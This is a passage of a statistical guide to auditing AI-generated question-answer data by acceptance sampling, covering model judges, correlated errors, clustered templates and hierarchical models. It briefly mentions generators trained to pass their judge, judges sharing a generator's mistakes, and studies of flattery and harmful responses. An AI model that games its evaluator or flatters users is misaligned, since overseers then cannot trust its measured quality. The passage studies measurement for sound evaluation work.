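When there are few human checks, the data alone barely separate the three unknowns. *A hierarchical Bayesian model for estimating age-specific COVID-19 infection fatality rates* (2023) handled this problem in antibody tests by using informative priors for their error rates. *Adversarial and Amiable Inference in Medical Diagnosis, Reliability, and Survival Analysis* (2017) cites Gastwirth, Johnson and Reneau, who found that inferences from AIDS screening were not credible unless both error rates were precisely known. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires only stated bounds on the judge's error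 rates, rather than a full prior, and combines them with a few human labels and many judge labels.

Published priors may also be unsuitable for rare defects. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) centres its prior for the rate on 50%, which puts 1% about three standard deviations away. Its treatment of repeated judgements is more useful because it treats one model's verdicts on the same item as correlated, so asking the same judge five times doesn't count as five independent reviews.

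### When a model judges everything and people check a part

In the usual two-stage design, the judge reviews the whole batch and people check a random sample of it. Prediction-powered inference uses the human checks to measure the judge's average error and subtracts it. Suppose the judge flags 3.9% of the 100,000 pairs. In a sample of 1,000, it flags 41 pairs and people find 12 wrong answers. The judge overstates the rate by 2.9 percentage points in the sample, so the estimate for the batch is 3.9% − 2.9%, or 1.0%.

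This is unbiased however bad the judge is, but it can be less precise than ignoring the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with a tuned version called PPI++. It starts from the human estimate and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's flagged rates in the batch and in the sample:

$$\hat\theta = \hat\theta_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{batch}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

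Setting λ = 1 gives the plain version, and λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is about 0.21, which gives 1.2% − 0.04%, or about 1.16%. If the judge checks the whole batch, Chen and colleagues' formulas give the plain version 3.1 times the variance of the human checks alone, and the tuned version 16% less variance than the human checks alone. Lin and colleagues' ATLAS uses predictions in a similar way.

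A 16% saving avoids about 160 out of 1,000 human checks, which saves $320 at $2 per check. Running the judge on the whole batch would cost more than that: $1,000, even at one cent per judgement. Raising the judge's specificity to 99.5% would increase the saving to 49%, while raising its sensitivity to 100% without changing specificity would increase it only to 24%. A team that can tune its judge should therefore reduce false alarms first.

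The same flags are more useful for deciding which pairs people should check. In the good batch, about 21% of flagged pairs are wrong, compared with 0.2% of the others. If about a quarter of the pairs people check are flagged, and the auditor weights the results by group size, the variance falls by about 65%. This assumes she knows roughly how the groups differ.

Uneven sampling can also make estimates less accurate. Choi and colleagues grouped a model's answers by its stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. Checking equal numbers from each group used too many checks on tiny groups, so the typical error was 4.6 points, compared with 2.5 when the numbers were proportional to group size.

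For a simple accept-or-reject decision, people can recheck only what the judge flags in a random sample. If the people are right, this removes the false alarms and leaves confirmed rates of 0.8% for a good batch and 4% for a bad one. The plan, which now counts confirmed defects, becomes (166, 3). People would check about six pairs in a good batch and eleven in a bad one, instead of 132.

That is a large saving, but it depends on the judge's sensitivity. If the judge catches only half of the wrong answers, a bad batch passes 40% of the time. The auditor should also have people check some unflagged pairs, and use a cautious estimate of the sensitivity when she sets the sample size.

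### Tests with real judges

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested the Rogan–Gladen correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. Using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, they calibrated on a random 10% of the human votes and estimated the win rates of six models on the rest. Over 100 such splits, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. The intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, which would be too wide to tell 1% from 5%.

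Lee and colleagues also found that, for all seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena, the human votes would have been better spent on a direct estimate. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to be worth calibrating. Their condition for worthwhile calibration is much harder to meet when defects are rare. At a true rate of 1%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than 99% for both.

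Choi and colleagues reached a similar result with multiple-choice questions. They had eight models grade one another's answers, which gave 56 pairings on each of two benchmarks. Calibrating the judge needed fewer human labels than a direct audit in only six pairings on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Even with an accurate judge, calibration could need more labels. Claude Sonnet 5 gave correct verdicts on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but calibrating it would have required four times as many human labels as a direct audit.

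*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents the method closest to acceptance sampling. It tests whether a model's failure rate is below a stated limit by converting the limit into an apparent rate, then lowering that rate to allow for uncertainty about the judge. In the running example, the 5% limit becomes an apparent rate of 6.9%. Suppose that, to measure the judge, people check 1,000 random pairs and find that ten are wrong. With a consumer's risk of 10%, the allowance is about one percentage point, and the team accepts the batch if the judge flags less than 5.8% of it.

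Their formula requires about 600 human checks for a good batch to pass 95% of the time, while the plan (132, 3) requires 132 and no judge. Feng and colleagues describe their guarantee as valid for finite samples, but their theorem adds an error term that shrinks only as the numbers of human-checked failures and successes grow. With ten wrong answers, that term may well matter. In their tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, using good judges worked considerably better than direct testing. Prediction-powered methods usually did even better, though they give less information about the kinds of mistakes the judge makes.

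Small calibration sets call for particular caution. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tests corrections on five collections of human and judge scores, giving each correction 5% to 40% of the human labels, with a minimum of 15. If 1% of the answers in a batch are wrong, a random sample of 15 answers, each with a human score and a judge score, will contain no wrong answers 86% of the time.

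*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers, after measuring a specificity of 91 out of 94. Three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. This uncertainty would matter little if half the pairs were positive, but with the judge in the running example, the defect rate could be anywhere from zero to about 4%.

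### When the judge's error rates change

Reusing an old calibration reduces the number of human checks needed. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid if the new batch has a different defect rate, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same. Prediction-powered estimates become biased if the defect rate changes, but they are the better choice when people check a random sample of the new batch itself, which avoids this bias.

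The judge's error rates often change, for example when a different model wrote the answers. Fiedler had the model Mistral Large judge biology answers from two other models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing. When Fiedler used the same calibration for both models' biology answers, the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

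For the same reason, planted errors are a risky substitute for natural ones. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a second model rewrote the flawed answers to 200 questions under the same instructions and the same check on how subtle the flaws were. Seven judges all scored worse on the rewritten answers, by 17.8 points on average. A sensitivity measured on one model's planted mistakes may therefore be far too high for another's. Wrong answers that people found in earlier batches from the same generator are a better test.

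A model judge's errors also depend on its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the examples shown to the judge while keeping the answers fixed. Examples that mostly ended in acceptance raised measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one video question-answering benchmark and 15.6 on another. Examples skewed towards rejection had no comparable effect, so this error makes data look better than it is. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging over at least four random selections of them. The auditor should measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity again after any change to the prompt.

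### Judges that share mistakes

A panel of judges would solve much of the problem if its members made independent mistakes. Suppose three judges, each with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, vote on every pair. If their errors were independent, a majority would flag only 0.26% of correct pairs, and the plan (132, 3) would accept a good batch 93% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real judges are from this ideal. Nine models from seven developers classified how two sentences relate, for 1,000 sentence pairs that 100 people each had labelled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For k judges with average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

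$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

which gives about 2.2 for the nine judges. No number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, barely more than the 71.8% for the best single model. It would have been right on about 94% if the models' errors had been independent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be matters of opinion. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was 0.44 on a second task with fixed answers.

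If errors in the panel of three judges have a correlation of 0.39 and follow a beta-binomial distribution, the majority flags 2.3% of correct pairs, compared with 0.26% if the errors were independent. A good batch then passes 42% of the time, which is better than the 26% for one judge but far below what the independent calculation predicts.

Choosing models from different companies may only slightly reduce the correlation between their errors. In Kohli's data, errors were only slightly more correlated within a model family than across families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge.

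A judge can also make the same mistakes as the generator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors. A judge that would choose the same wrong answer as the generator will pass it. If the judge would fail on half the questions that the generator gets wrong, and would choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it will pass 30% of the generator's wrong answers for this reason alone.

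*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Three models judged the same answers, including their own, for faithfulness to source documents. Judges were only 0.5 points less likely to catch errors in their own model's answers, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points less likely to 1.7 points more likely. However, the researchers had planted these errors, so the model might not make such mistakes itself. It is still safest to have people check a random part of each generator's output, especially when the generator is trained to pass the judge.

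### The CyberGym audit

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) shows how much work it takes to check a model's labels. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks that test whether AI agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Ding and Wu checked whether each task's materials all described the same defect. A language model labelled every task twice with the same prompt, without seeing its first answer the second time. The two rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks, and experts settled the other 107.

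Since the same model can make the same mistake twice, they drew a random sample from each category of agreed labels. Two people reviewed each of the 90 sampled tasks without seeing the model's label:

| Agreed label | Tasks | Reviewed | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,134 | 40 | 0 |
| Fixed version still has a matching defect | 149 | 25 | 2 |
| Description and patch point to another defect | 98 | 18 | 0 |
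| Misleading description | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Unrelated patch | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Two changes in 90 is 2.2%, but Ding and Wu sampled the smaller categories more heavily. Weighting each category by its size gives 149/1,400 × 2/25, or 0.85%, which is about 12 wrong labels.

They warn against treating 0.85% as an upper limit, because the calculation counts a category as perfect if its sample contained no mistakes. With a uniform prior for each category, which is rather pessimistic, the expected number of wrong labels is about 48, or 3.4%. Most of the difference comes from the first category, where people reviewed only 40 of 1,134 tasks.

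Any inconsistencies that the model missed twice would also be in that category. Human reviewers checked 40 of its tasks and found no mistakes, which puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 7.5%, or 85 tasks, even if the reviewers were always right. The audit reported 338 inconsistent tasks, so the true number could be a quarter higher. Reviewing another 40 tasks from this category without finding a mistake would halve the limit.

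## Sampling when defects come in clusters

Wrong answers are rarely spread evenly across a batch. One badly worded template can spoil all 50 outputs generated from it, and an annotator who misreads the instructions can repeat the same mistake in thousands of labels. Whether this clustering makes a sampling plan unreliable depends on how the auditor draws the items and what she wants to claim.

### Where a plan needs independence

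Klie and colleagues assume that all errors are independent and identically distributed, but they acknowledge that this needs checking because labels can depend on the text or the annotator. Their method does not need the assumption, because they draw items at random from a finished dataset, and the hypergeometric formula then holds however the errors are arranged. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a similar result by Abadie and colleagues, who found that whether clustering matters depends on how researchers sample and assign treatments, not just on correlation within groups.

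Independence between defects does matter when the auditor draws items in groups, makes a claim about the process rather than the batch, or builds a prior from counts of items.

Suppose 100 of the 2,000 templates produce only wrong answers and the others only correct ones. The defect rate is 5%, and with a simple random sample the plan (132, 3) accepts the batch 9.9% of the time, as before. Suppose instead that, to save effort, the auditor picks six templates at random and reads 22 outputs from each, which is still 132 in total. A single bad template now produces 22 wrong answers and fails the batch, so the batch passes only if all six templates are good. The probability of this is 0.95⁶, or about 73.5%. Reading all 50 outputs from each of the six templates would not lower that probability.

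The data team might never notice the problem, because a batch with only 1% bad templates would pass 94% of the time, almost as often as under simple random sampling. Nearly all the extra risk falls on the team that trains the model. Taking one output from each of 132 templates removes that extra risk, and the batch with 5% bad templates then passes about 9% of the time.

### The design effect

Most templates are neither wholly good nor wholly bad. The intraclass correlation, which the auditor estimated for past batches when she set her prior, also measures how alike the outputs of one template are. Suppose each template has its own defect rate, and these rates have mean p and variance τ². Hund, Bedrick and Pagano (2015), in *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys*, define this correlation as

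$$\rho = \frac{\tau^2}{p(1-p)}$$

It reaches 1 if every template is wholly good or wholly bad. Two outputs of the same template have covariance ρp(1 − p). The number of wrong answers Y among m outputs of one template therefore has a variance made up of m individual variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = m\,p(1-p) + m(m-1)\,\rho\, p(1-p) = m\,p(1-p)\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

If the auditor picks the templates independently, their variances add up, and the factor in square brackets, called the design effect, applies to the whole sample. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would be equally informative. With m = 22 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 5.2, so 132 pairs have an effective sample size of about 25. Reading more outputs of the same six templates could never raise the effective sample size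 above 6/0.2, or 30.

The effective sample size describes the variance of an estimate, but a plan's risks depend on the whole distribution of the number of defects in the sample. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls putting the effective sample size into a binomial formula a first-order heuristic and recommends the beta-binomial distribution instead. With ρ = 0.2 and a beta distribution of template rates, the plan with six templates accepts a batch with 5% wrong answers 37% of the time and rejects a batch with 1% wrong answers 13% of the time.

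The heuristic is especially inaccurate for samples without a defect. At a 5% defect rate, a binomial calculation with 25 items gives a 27% chance that all 132 pairs are correct, while the beta-binomial gives 9%. The 9% depends on assuming a beta distribution. If 21% of the templates had 24% wrong answers and the rest had none, the mean and the correlation would be the same, but the chance of a clean sample would be 25%. Hund and colleagues found that the choice of distribution hardly changed the risks of their health surveys, but those surveys allowed several defects, so an auditor who accepts only clean samples from a few templates can't rely on that finding.

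### Claims about the process and priors from old audits

A simple random sample can be used to judge the batch, but the team may also want to know how the pipeline will perform on new templates. Suppose the 100,000 pairs came from only 20 templates, with 5,000 outputs each and a correlation of 0.2 within each template. A simple random sample of 132 pairs would then provide about as much information about new templates as 57 independent pairs, because many of the sampled pairs share a template. Reading the entire batch would provide only as much as 100 independent pairs. With 2,000 templates, this problem almost disappears because few pairs in a sample of 132 share a template.

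Clustering also makes batches from the same process vary more. If a process has a 1% defect rate, 50 outputs per template and ρ = 0.2, the number of wrong answers in a batch of 100,000 has a standard deviation of about 103 instead of 31. The batch's defect rate therefore typically lies between 0.8% and 1.2%.

Clustered sampling can also distort a prior. The auditor fitted Beta(1, 49) because the defect counts in her ten past audits had a variance of 19.2, which was too high for batches of equal quality. That was sound because she had drawn the pairs at random. If she had instead read 20 outputs from each of ten templates, a correlation of 0.2 between outputs from the same template would have produced a variance of about 18.8 even if all the batches had been equally good. The prior would then have reflected her sampling method rather than differences in batch quality. An auditor should therefore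 find out how the samples were drawn before using old counts.

### Plans for sampling in groups

Public-health researchers, who call acceptance sampling "lot quality assurance sampling", often have to sample in groups because travelling to scattered households is expensive. In *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013) designed checks of whether registers kept by community health workers in Rwanda gave the correct number of young children. Each worker visits 40 to 60 households, much as an annotator labels a share of a dataset.

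An area counted as good if at most 5% of its records were wrong and as bad if at least 25% were, and both risks had to stay below 10%. With independent errors, 20 households would be enough, with at most two wrong records allowed. The researchers assumed a correlation of 0.1 between records kept by the same worker and used the beta-binomial distribution to find these plans:

| Workers | Households per worker | Total households | Most wrong records allowed |
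|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 45 | 5 |
| 2 | 68 | 136 | 16 |

The last plan is impossible because no worker has 68 households. At a correlation of 0.15, no plan with two workers meets the limits, however many households each has. Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues give a lower bound for the number of groups, which is the correlation times the sample size that would be enough without clustering.

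This bound is 27 templates for the generated pairs, with rates of 1% and 5%, risks of 5% and 10%, and a correlation of 0.2. The same kind of search gives the plans below. The last column is for a reviewer who must also spend nine minutes reading a source document for each new template.

| Outputs per template | Templates | Pairs inspected | Acceptance number | Review time at 3 minutes a pair | Time including source documents |
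|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 132 | 3 | 6.6 hours | 26.4 hours |
| 2 | 83 | 166 | 4 | 8.3 hours | 20.8 hours |
| 5 | 49 | 245 | 6 | 12.3 hours | 19.6 hours |

If a new template costs nothing extra, grouping only adds work. If each template needs a long introduction, reading several outputs saves time even though each additional one tells the auditor less. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the best number of repeated runs per coding problem from the same trade-off. In the notation used here, it is

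$$m^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a new group}}{\text{cost of one more item}} \times \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

With nine minutes, three minutes and ρ = 0.2, this gives 3.5 outputs per template.

Marchesin and Silvello, in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*, measured such savings on databases of facts. They assumed that an annotator needs 45 seconds to identify the person or thing a fact is about and 25 seconds to check the fact. On NELL, a collection of sports facts, estimating accuracy to within five percentage points took 116 facts and 2.13 hours with simple random sampling. Sampling up to three facts per subject took 128 facts but only 1.60 hours. On a synthetic database of 101 million facts the saving was more than half, but they had assigned its errors at a fixed rate, without clustering by subject, so the saving on real data would probably be smaller.

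Underestimating the correlation weakens a plan's protection. Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues tested a plan with four workers and 20 households, designed for a correlation of 0.01. When the true correlation was 0.2, the plan passed bad areas 17% of the time instead of under 10%. A plan with nine workers and 27 households, designed for the same low correlation, passed them 11% of the time. Using more groups therefore helps protect against a wrong guess about the correlation.

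Sampling a few items from each of many groups does not protect against causes that groups share. Olives, Pagano and colleagues (2009), in *Cluster designs to assess the prevalence of acute malnutrition*, simulated surveys of 67 groups of three children. The surveys should rarely have classed a malnutrition rate of 10% as low. When the groups were independent, they made this error 5% of the time if children within a group were uncorrelated and 10% of the time if their correlation was 0.25. When children in different groups also had a correlation of 0.05, the error rate rose to about 39%.

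Part of that jump arises because the simulation counts some correct classifications as errors. If children throughout an area are correlated, the area's actual rate varies around 10%, so some areas classed as low really were low. In an AI pipeline, a faulty system prompt that affects every template would have a similar effect. A random sample would still lead to a correct judgment of the current batch, but even thousands of templates would provide little evidence about batches made with another prompt.

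### Tests that follow one another

Defects can also cluster in time. A model that writes its answers in one long session may repeat an early mistake because the mistake remains in the text it is working from. In 1973, Klotz published a simple statistical model of this kind of dependence. Its two parameters are x, the long-run failure rate, and λ, the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another.

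These two numbers determine q, the probability that a failure follows a success. Since the failure rate stays constant, x must equal xλ + (1 − x)q, so q = (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). A run of n tests without a failure requires a success at the start and n − 1 further successes, each with probability 1 − q:

$$P(\text{no failures in } n \text{ tests}) = (1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

If λ = x, the tests are independent. At a 1% failure rate, 299 tests then have a 5% chance of all succeeding, so a clean run is fairly strong evidence that the rate is below 1%. If half of all failures are followed by another (λ = 0.5), the chance of a clean run rises to 22%, because failures are just as common on average but arrive in bursts with longer clean stretches between them. The tester would need 591 clean tests to bring the chance down to 5%. If λ = 1, the system either always succeeds or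 always fails, so the chance of a clean run is 99% however many tests are run.

This kind of correlation fades quickly with distance. In the example, it falls from 0.495 between neighbouring tests to less than 0.001 between tests ten places apart. It will therefore hardly affect an auditor who draws 132 outputs at random from a long run, but it may affect one who reads the first 132. Salako and Zhao (2022) note in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that the Klotz model leaves out periodic correlations and failure rates that change over time.

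Serial dependence also affects how much batches vary. With the parameters above, the number of defects in a batch of 100,000 has a standard deviation of about 54, compared with 31 for independent items. In *Assessment of acceptance sampling plans using posterior distribution for a dependent process*, Mergen and Deligonul (2010) derive the prior for a batch's defect rate from a Markov model, in which each item's quality depends on the one before. They then judge a sampling plan by the defect rates in the batches it accepts.

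### What a small doubt about independence does

The tester usually doesn't know λ, so Salako and Zhao let her state a prior for the failure rate x and a probability that the tests are positively correlated. Many joint distributions of x and λ fit both. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, finds the one that gives the lowest posterior probability that the failure rate is within the limit.

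The main example is based on the safety system of a nuclear power station, with a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands. The assessor assigns a 5% probability to the tests being positively correlated and another 5% to their being negatively correlated. If she assumed independence, her confidence that the system meets the limit would approach certainty as tests without failures accumulated. Her conservative confidence rises more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero. The possibility of negative correlation has almost no effect on this.

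Their formula gives a similar result for the generator of the question-and-answer pairs. Suppose the auditor has a Beta(1, 49) prior, sets the limit at 5% wrong answers and has a 5% doubt about positive correlation only:

| Clean tests in a row | Probability the rate is at most 5%, independent tests | Lowest probability with 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 92.5% |
| 50 | 99.4% | 91.1% |
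| 132 | 99.99% | 85.2% |
| 299 | over 99.99% | 74.9% |

Good results can reduce confidence here because the worst-case prior assigns perfect correlation only to generators whose failure rate is somewhat above the limit. Such a generator has about a 94% chance of passing every test, however many are run. An acceptable generator with independent tests becomes less likely to pass them all as the number of tests grows, unless its failure rate is tiny.

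This is a very pessimistic way to distribute 5% of doubt. If the auditor thinks perfect correlation is equally likely at every failure rate, the probability after 299 clean tests is 98%. That is still lower than if the tests were assumed independent, but it is no reason to stop testing. The conservative bound is most useful as a warning that more tests of the same kind can't resolve doubts about the tests themselves, such as whether they are all too easy or the checker is missing failures.

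*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the analysis to other cases. If the software might be free of faults, failure-free tests no longer destroy confidence. With a 70% prior probability of perfection and a 5% doubt about positive correlation, the lower bound on confidence rises towards 93%, but few people would assign a language model such a high probability of perfection.

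A few failures can also help, because a mixture of successes and failures rules out perfect correlation, under which the system would fail either every time or never. Further successes can then raise confidence towards certainty, though each failure greatly increases the number of tests required. However, if the failures are isolated and the assessor's prior probability of positive correlation is at least as high as her probability that the system meets its design target, further testing cannot lift the lower bound above zero.

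Even a very small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the bound on the failure rate. In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who assumes independence can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.005%. With a 0.35% doubt about independence, the bound rises to 10%, over 2,000 times higher.

### How strongly AI outputs cluster

Recent studies suggest that answers to the same prompt are often moderately correlated. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examined when language models name people, found a correlation of 0.258 within prompts. With 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and excessive agreement in Google's Gemini models, put 350 prompts to eight model versions under three sets of instructions. It found a correlation of 0.171, so its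 8,830 responses gave as much information as about 1,716 independent ones. Its published intervals, which assumed independence, were about 2.3 times too narrow.

Shared source material has a similar effect. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) studied AI agents working in code repositories and found correlations between sessions in the same repository of 0.155 for departures from the agent's plan, 0.082 for omissions and 0.153 for repairs. Questions generated from the same document will probably have correlated defects too.

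Research on health workers is the closest guide for annotators. Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.28 for how well nurses communicated and a median of 0.2 for the quality of care within health facilities. They caution that good care differs from accurate record-keeping, so these figures are only a rough starting point for labelling work.

Repeated attempts at the same task are much more alike. Zhou and colleagues had 16 models solve 99 programming problems five times with each of two prompts. The correlation between runs on the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. On average, a model's five runs either all succeeded or all failed on about 80% of the problems. At a correlation of 0.744, 50 attempts at a problem would be only as informative as 1.3 independent ones for predicting performance on new problems. The runs used a low temperature, which makes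 a model's outputs less varied, so runs at a higher temperature may be less alike. Templates that ask for 50 different questions should also produce less correlated results than 50 attempts at one question.

In their study, the correct width of the interval depends heavily on whether the claim is about new problems or only the 99 problems tested. If an analyst pools all 495 runs of one model and treats them as independent, the interval is about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about these 99. The models attempted all 99 problems, so differences between problems add no sampling error to a claim about that fixed set.

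An auditor can miss groups made up of near-duplicates. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all their outputs as one group. Grouping this way reduced 195 prompt identifiers in one test set to 75 distinct prompts. The 2,000 templates in the running example might similarly be 500 ideas, each worded in four ways, in which case the auditor should group by idea.

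When responses are clustered by prompt, a published count of failed prompts may not reveal the rate per response. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a safety test in the documentation for Anthropic's Claude 2 model. For four of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That supports a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But the testers sampled five responses per prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were judged more harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

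Repeated verdicts from one judge are similarly redundant. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* found that ten ratings of the same item provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

### Hierarchical models

The design effect handles one kind of group. In practice an answer may share its template with some answers, its source document with others and its reviewer with others again. A hierarchical model gives each group an effect of its own and estimates how much the effects vary. For the generated pairs it could take the form

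$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{pair } i \text{ is wrong}) = \mu + a_{\text{template}(i)} + b_{\text{document}(i)}$$

where the logit turns a probability into log-odds, and the template and document effects come from normal distributions with unknown standard deviations. If all templates behave alike, the estimated spread of the template effects will be small, and the model will treat the answers almost as independent.

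*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) is a hierarchical Bayesian framework developed at the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations with a nested structure. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) evaluated 72 separately trained models on the same items, so its hierarchical analysis included one effect for each item and another for each trained model. Its priors for the standard deviations of these two sets of effects allowed considerable variation but made extreme values unlikely. *DEPART* (2026) used a hierarchical model to separate differences between languages from differences specific to a model or a benchmark. This approach helps when some combinations of language, model and benchmark have only one or two results, because it estimates them partly from the others.

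Under a hierarchical model, the same number of wrong answers can lead to different conclusions depending on how they are spread across templates. Suppose the auditor has a Beta(1, 49) prior for the average defect rate, reads 22 outputs from each of six templates and finds three wrong answers. If she ignores the templates, the probability that the rate exceeds 5% is 1.8%. With beta-distributed template rates and a known within-template correlation of 0.2, the probability is about 5% if all three wrong answers came from one template, and about 27% if they came from three different templates. Three wrong answers in one template could be due to a single fault, while errors in half of the sampled templates suggest that faults are common. If she also had to estimate the correlation, the scattered errors would be evidence that it was lower than 0.2, which would reduce the 27%.

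Hierarchical models can also fail in practice. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* tried models with repository effects, but the models converged unreliably on its skewed data, so it used ordinary regressions with standard errors adjusted for clustering by repository. The simplest intervals, based on the normal approximation, are a poor substitute when samples are small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against them, partly because evaluation questions are often correlated, and finds that suitable Bayesian intervals are much more reliable.

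### Estimating the correlation from a pilot

An auditor who wants to sample in groups can estimate the correlation from a small pilot, inspecting the same number of outputs from each of several randomly chosen templates. Hund and colleagues calculate the correlation with almost the same formula as Young-Xu and Chan, but they use templates instead of past batches and divide by k − 1 instead of k.

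For example, suppose she reads two outputs from each of 100 templates and finds ten wrong answers. The estimate depends on how many templates have both outputs wrong:

| Templates with both outputs wrong | Templates with one output wrong | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.38 |

Even after ten hours of review, one template more or less can double the estimate or reduce it to zero. Zhou and colleagues had an easier task because their models failed often. In their data, two or three runs on half the problems were enough to predict the correlation on the other half with an average error of about 0.1.

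Very small pilots can also give biased estimates of the correlation. In simulations by Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues with a true correlation of 0.1 and 5% wrong records, the estimates averaged 0.04 with nine households from each of four workers and 0.16 with three households from each of nine workers. In each design, more than a quarter of the samples contained no wrong records and so gave no estimate. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for reliable variance estimates.

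Older data can help estimate the correlation within clusters if it comes from batches with similar defect rates. Hund and colleagues found that this correlation fell as vaccination coverage rose, so an estimate from an area with low coverage did not suit one with high coverage. Assuming a fixed spread between groups carries the same risk. A standard deviation of ten percentage points between templates is plausible if half the answers are wrong, but impossible at a 1% defect rate, because it would require a correlation above 1.

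Because the estimate is so uncertain, the auditor should choose a value towards the high end of the plausible range or use a sampling method that doesn't need one. For the 100,000 pairs, she can draw 132 pairs at random from the frozen list, or draw 132 templates at random and take one random output from each. The second method works without adjustment because every template has 50 outputs. If templates had different numbers of outputs, she would have to give larger ones a proportionally higher chance of selection to keep every pair equally likely to enter the sample.

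Reading several outputs per template is worthwhile mainly when each template takes a long time to understand. The auditor should then use as many templates as she has time for and calculate the acceptance number from the beta-binomial distribution. She can also read more outputs from any template that produced a wrong answer, which helps find faults the team can repair. She must leave these extra outputs out of the count because she chose them after seeing a defect.

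## Handling batches that change or are resubmitted

A sampling verdict applies to the items on the frozen list, so the team can rely on it for training or release only if they use the same set the auditor inspected. This is the fixed-batch assumption, and anyone can check it against the stored hash. Data seldom goes straight from inspection to training. Teams filter it, remove duplicates, mix it with other sources and add to it, and each step can change the defect rate.

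Small edits barely change a batch's error rate. Changing k pairs changes the number of wrong answers by at most k, so correcting the three wrong answers in a sample lowers the error rate of a 100,000-pair batch by 0.003 percentage points. But if a script that reformats every answer cuts off long ones, it can make any number of answers wrong, and the old verdict no longer applies.

### Filters, duplicates and repeated sources

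A filter can raise the defect rate by removing correct answers. Suppose a batch of 100,000 pairs has 3% wrong answers, and a length filter removes 20,000 pairs with correct answers. The remaining 80,000 pairs have 3.75% wrong answers.

The team can still use the old sample if it chose the filter without looking at the sampled verdicts, because the sampled pairs that survive are then a random sample of the filtered batch. About 106 of the 132 would survive here, and a sample of that size can contain at most two wrong answers to keep the consumer's risk below 10%. A batch that passed with three wrong answers would therefore fail if all three survived the filter. If three were allowed, a filtered batch with 5% wrong answers would pass 22% of the time.

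If the team instead designs the filter to remove the mistakes found in the sample, the sampled pairs that pass it will look almost perfect for that reason alone, so the team needs to draw a new sample from the filtered batch.

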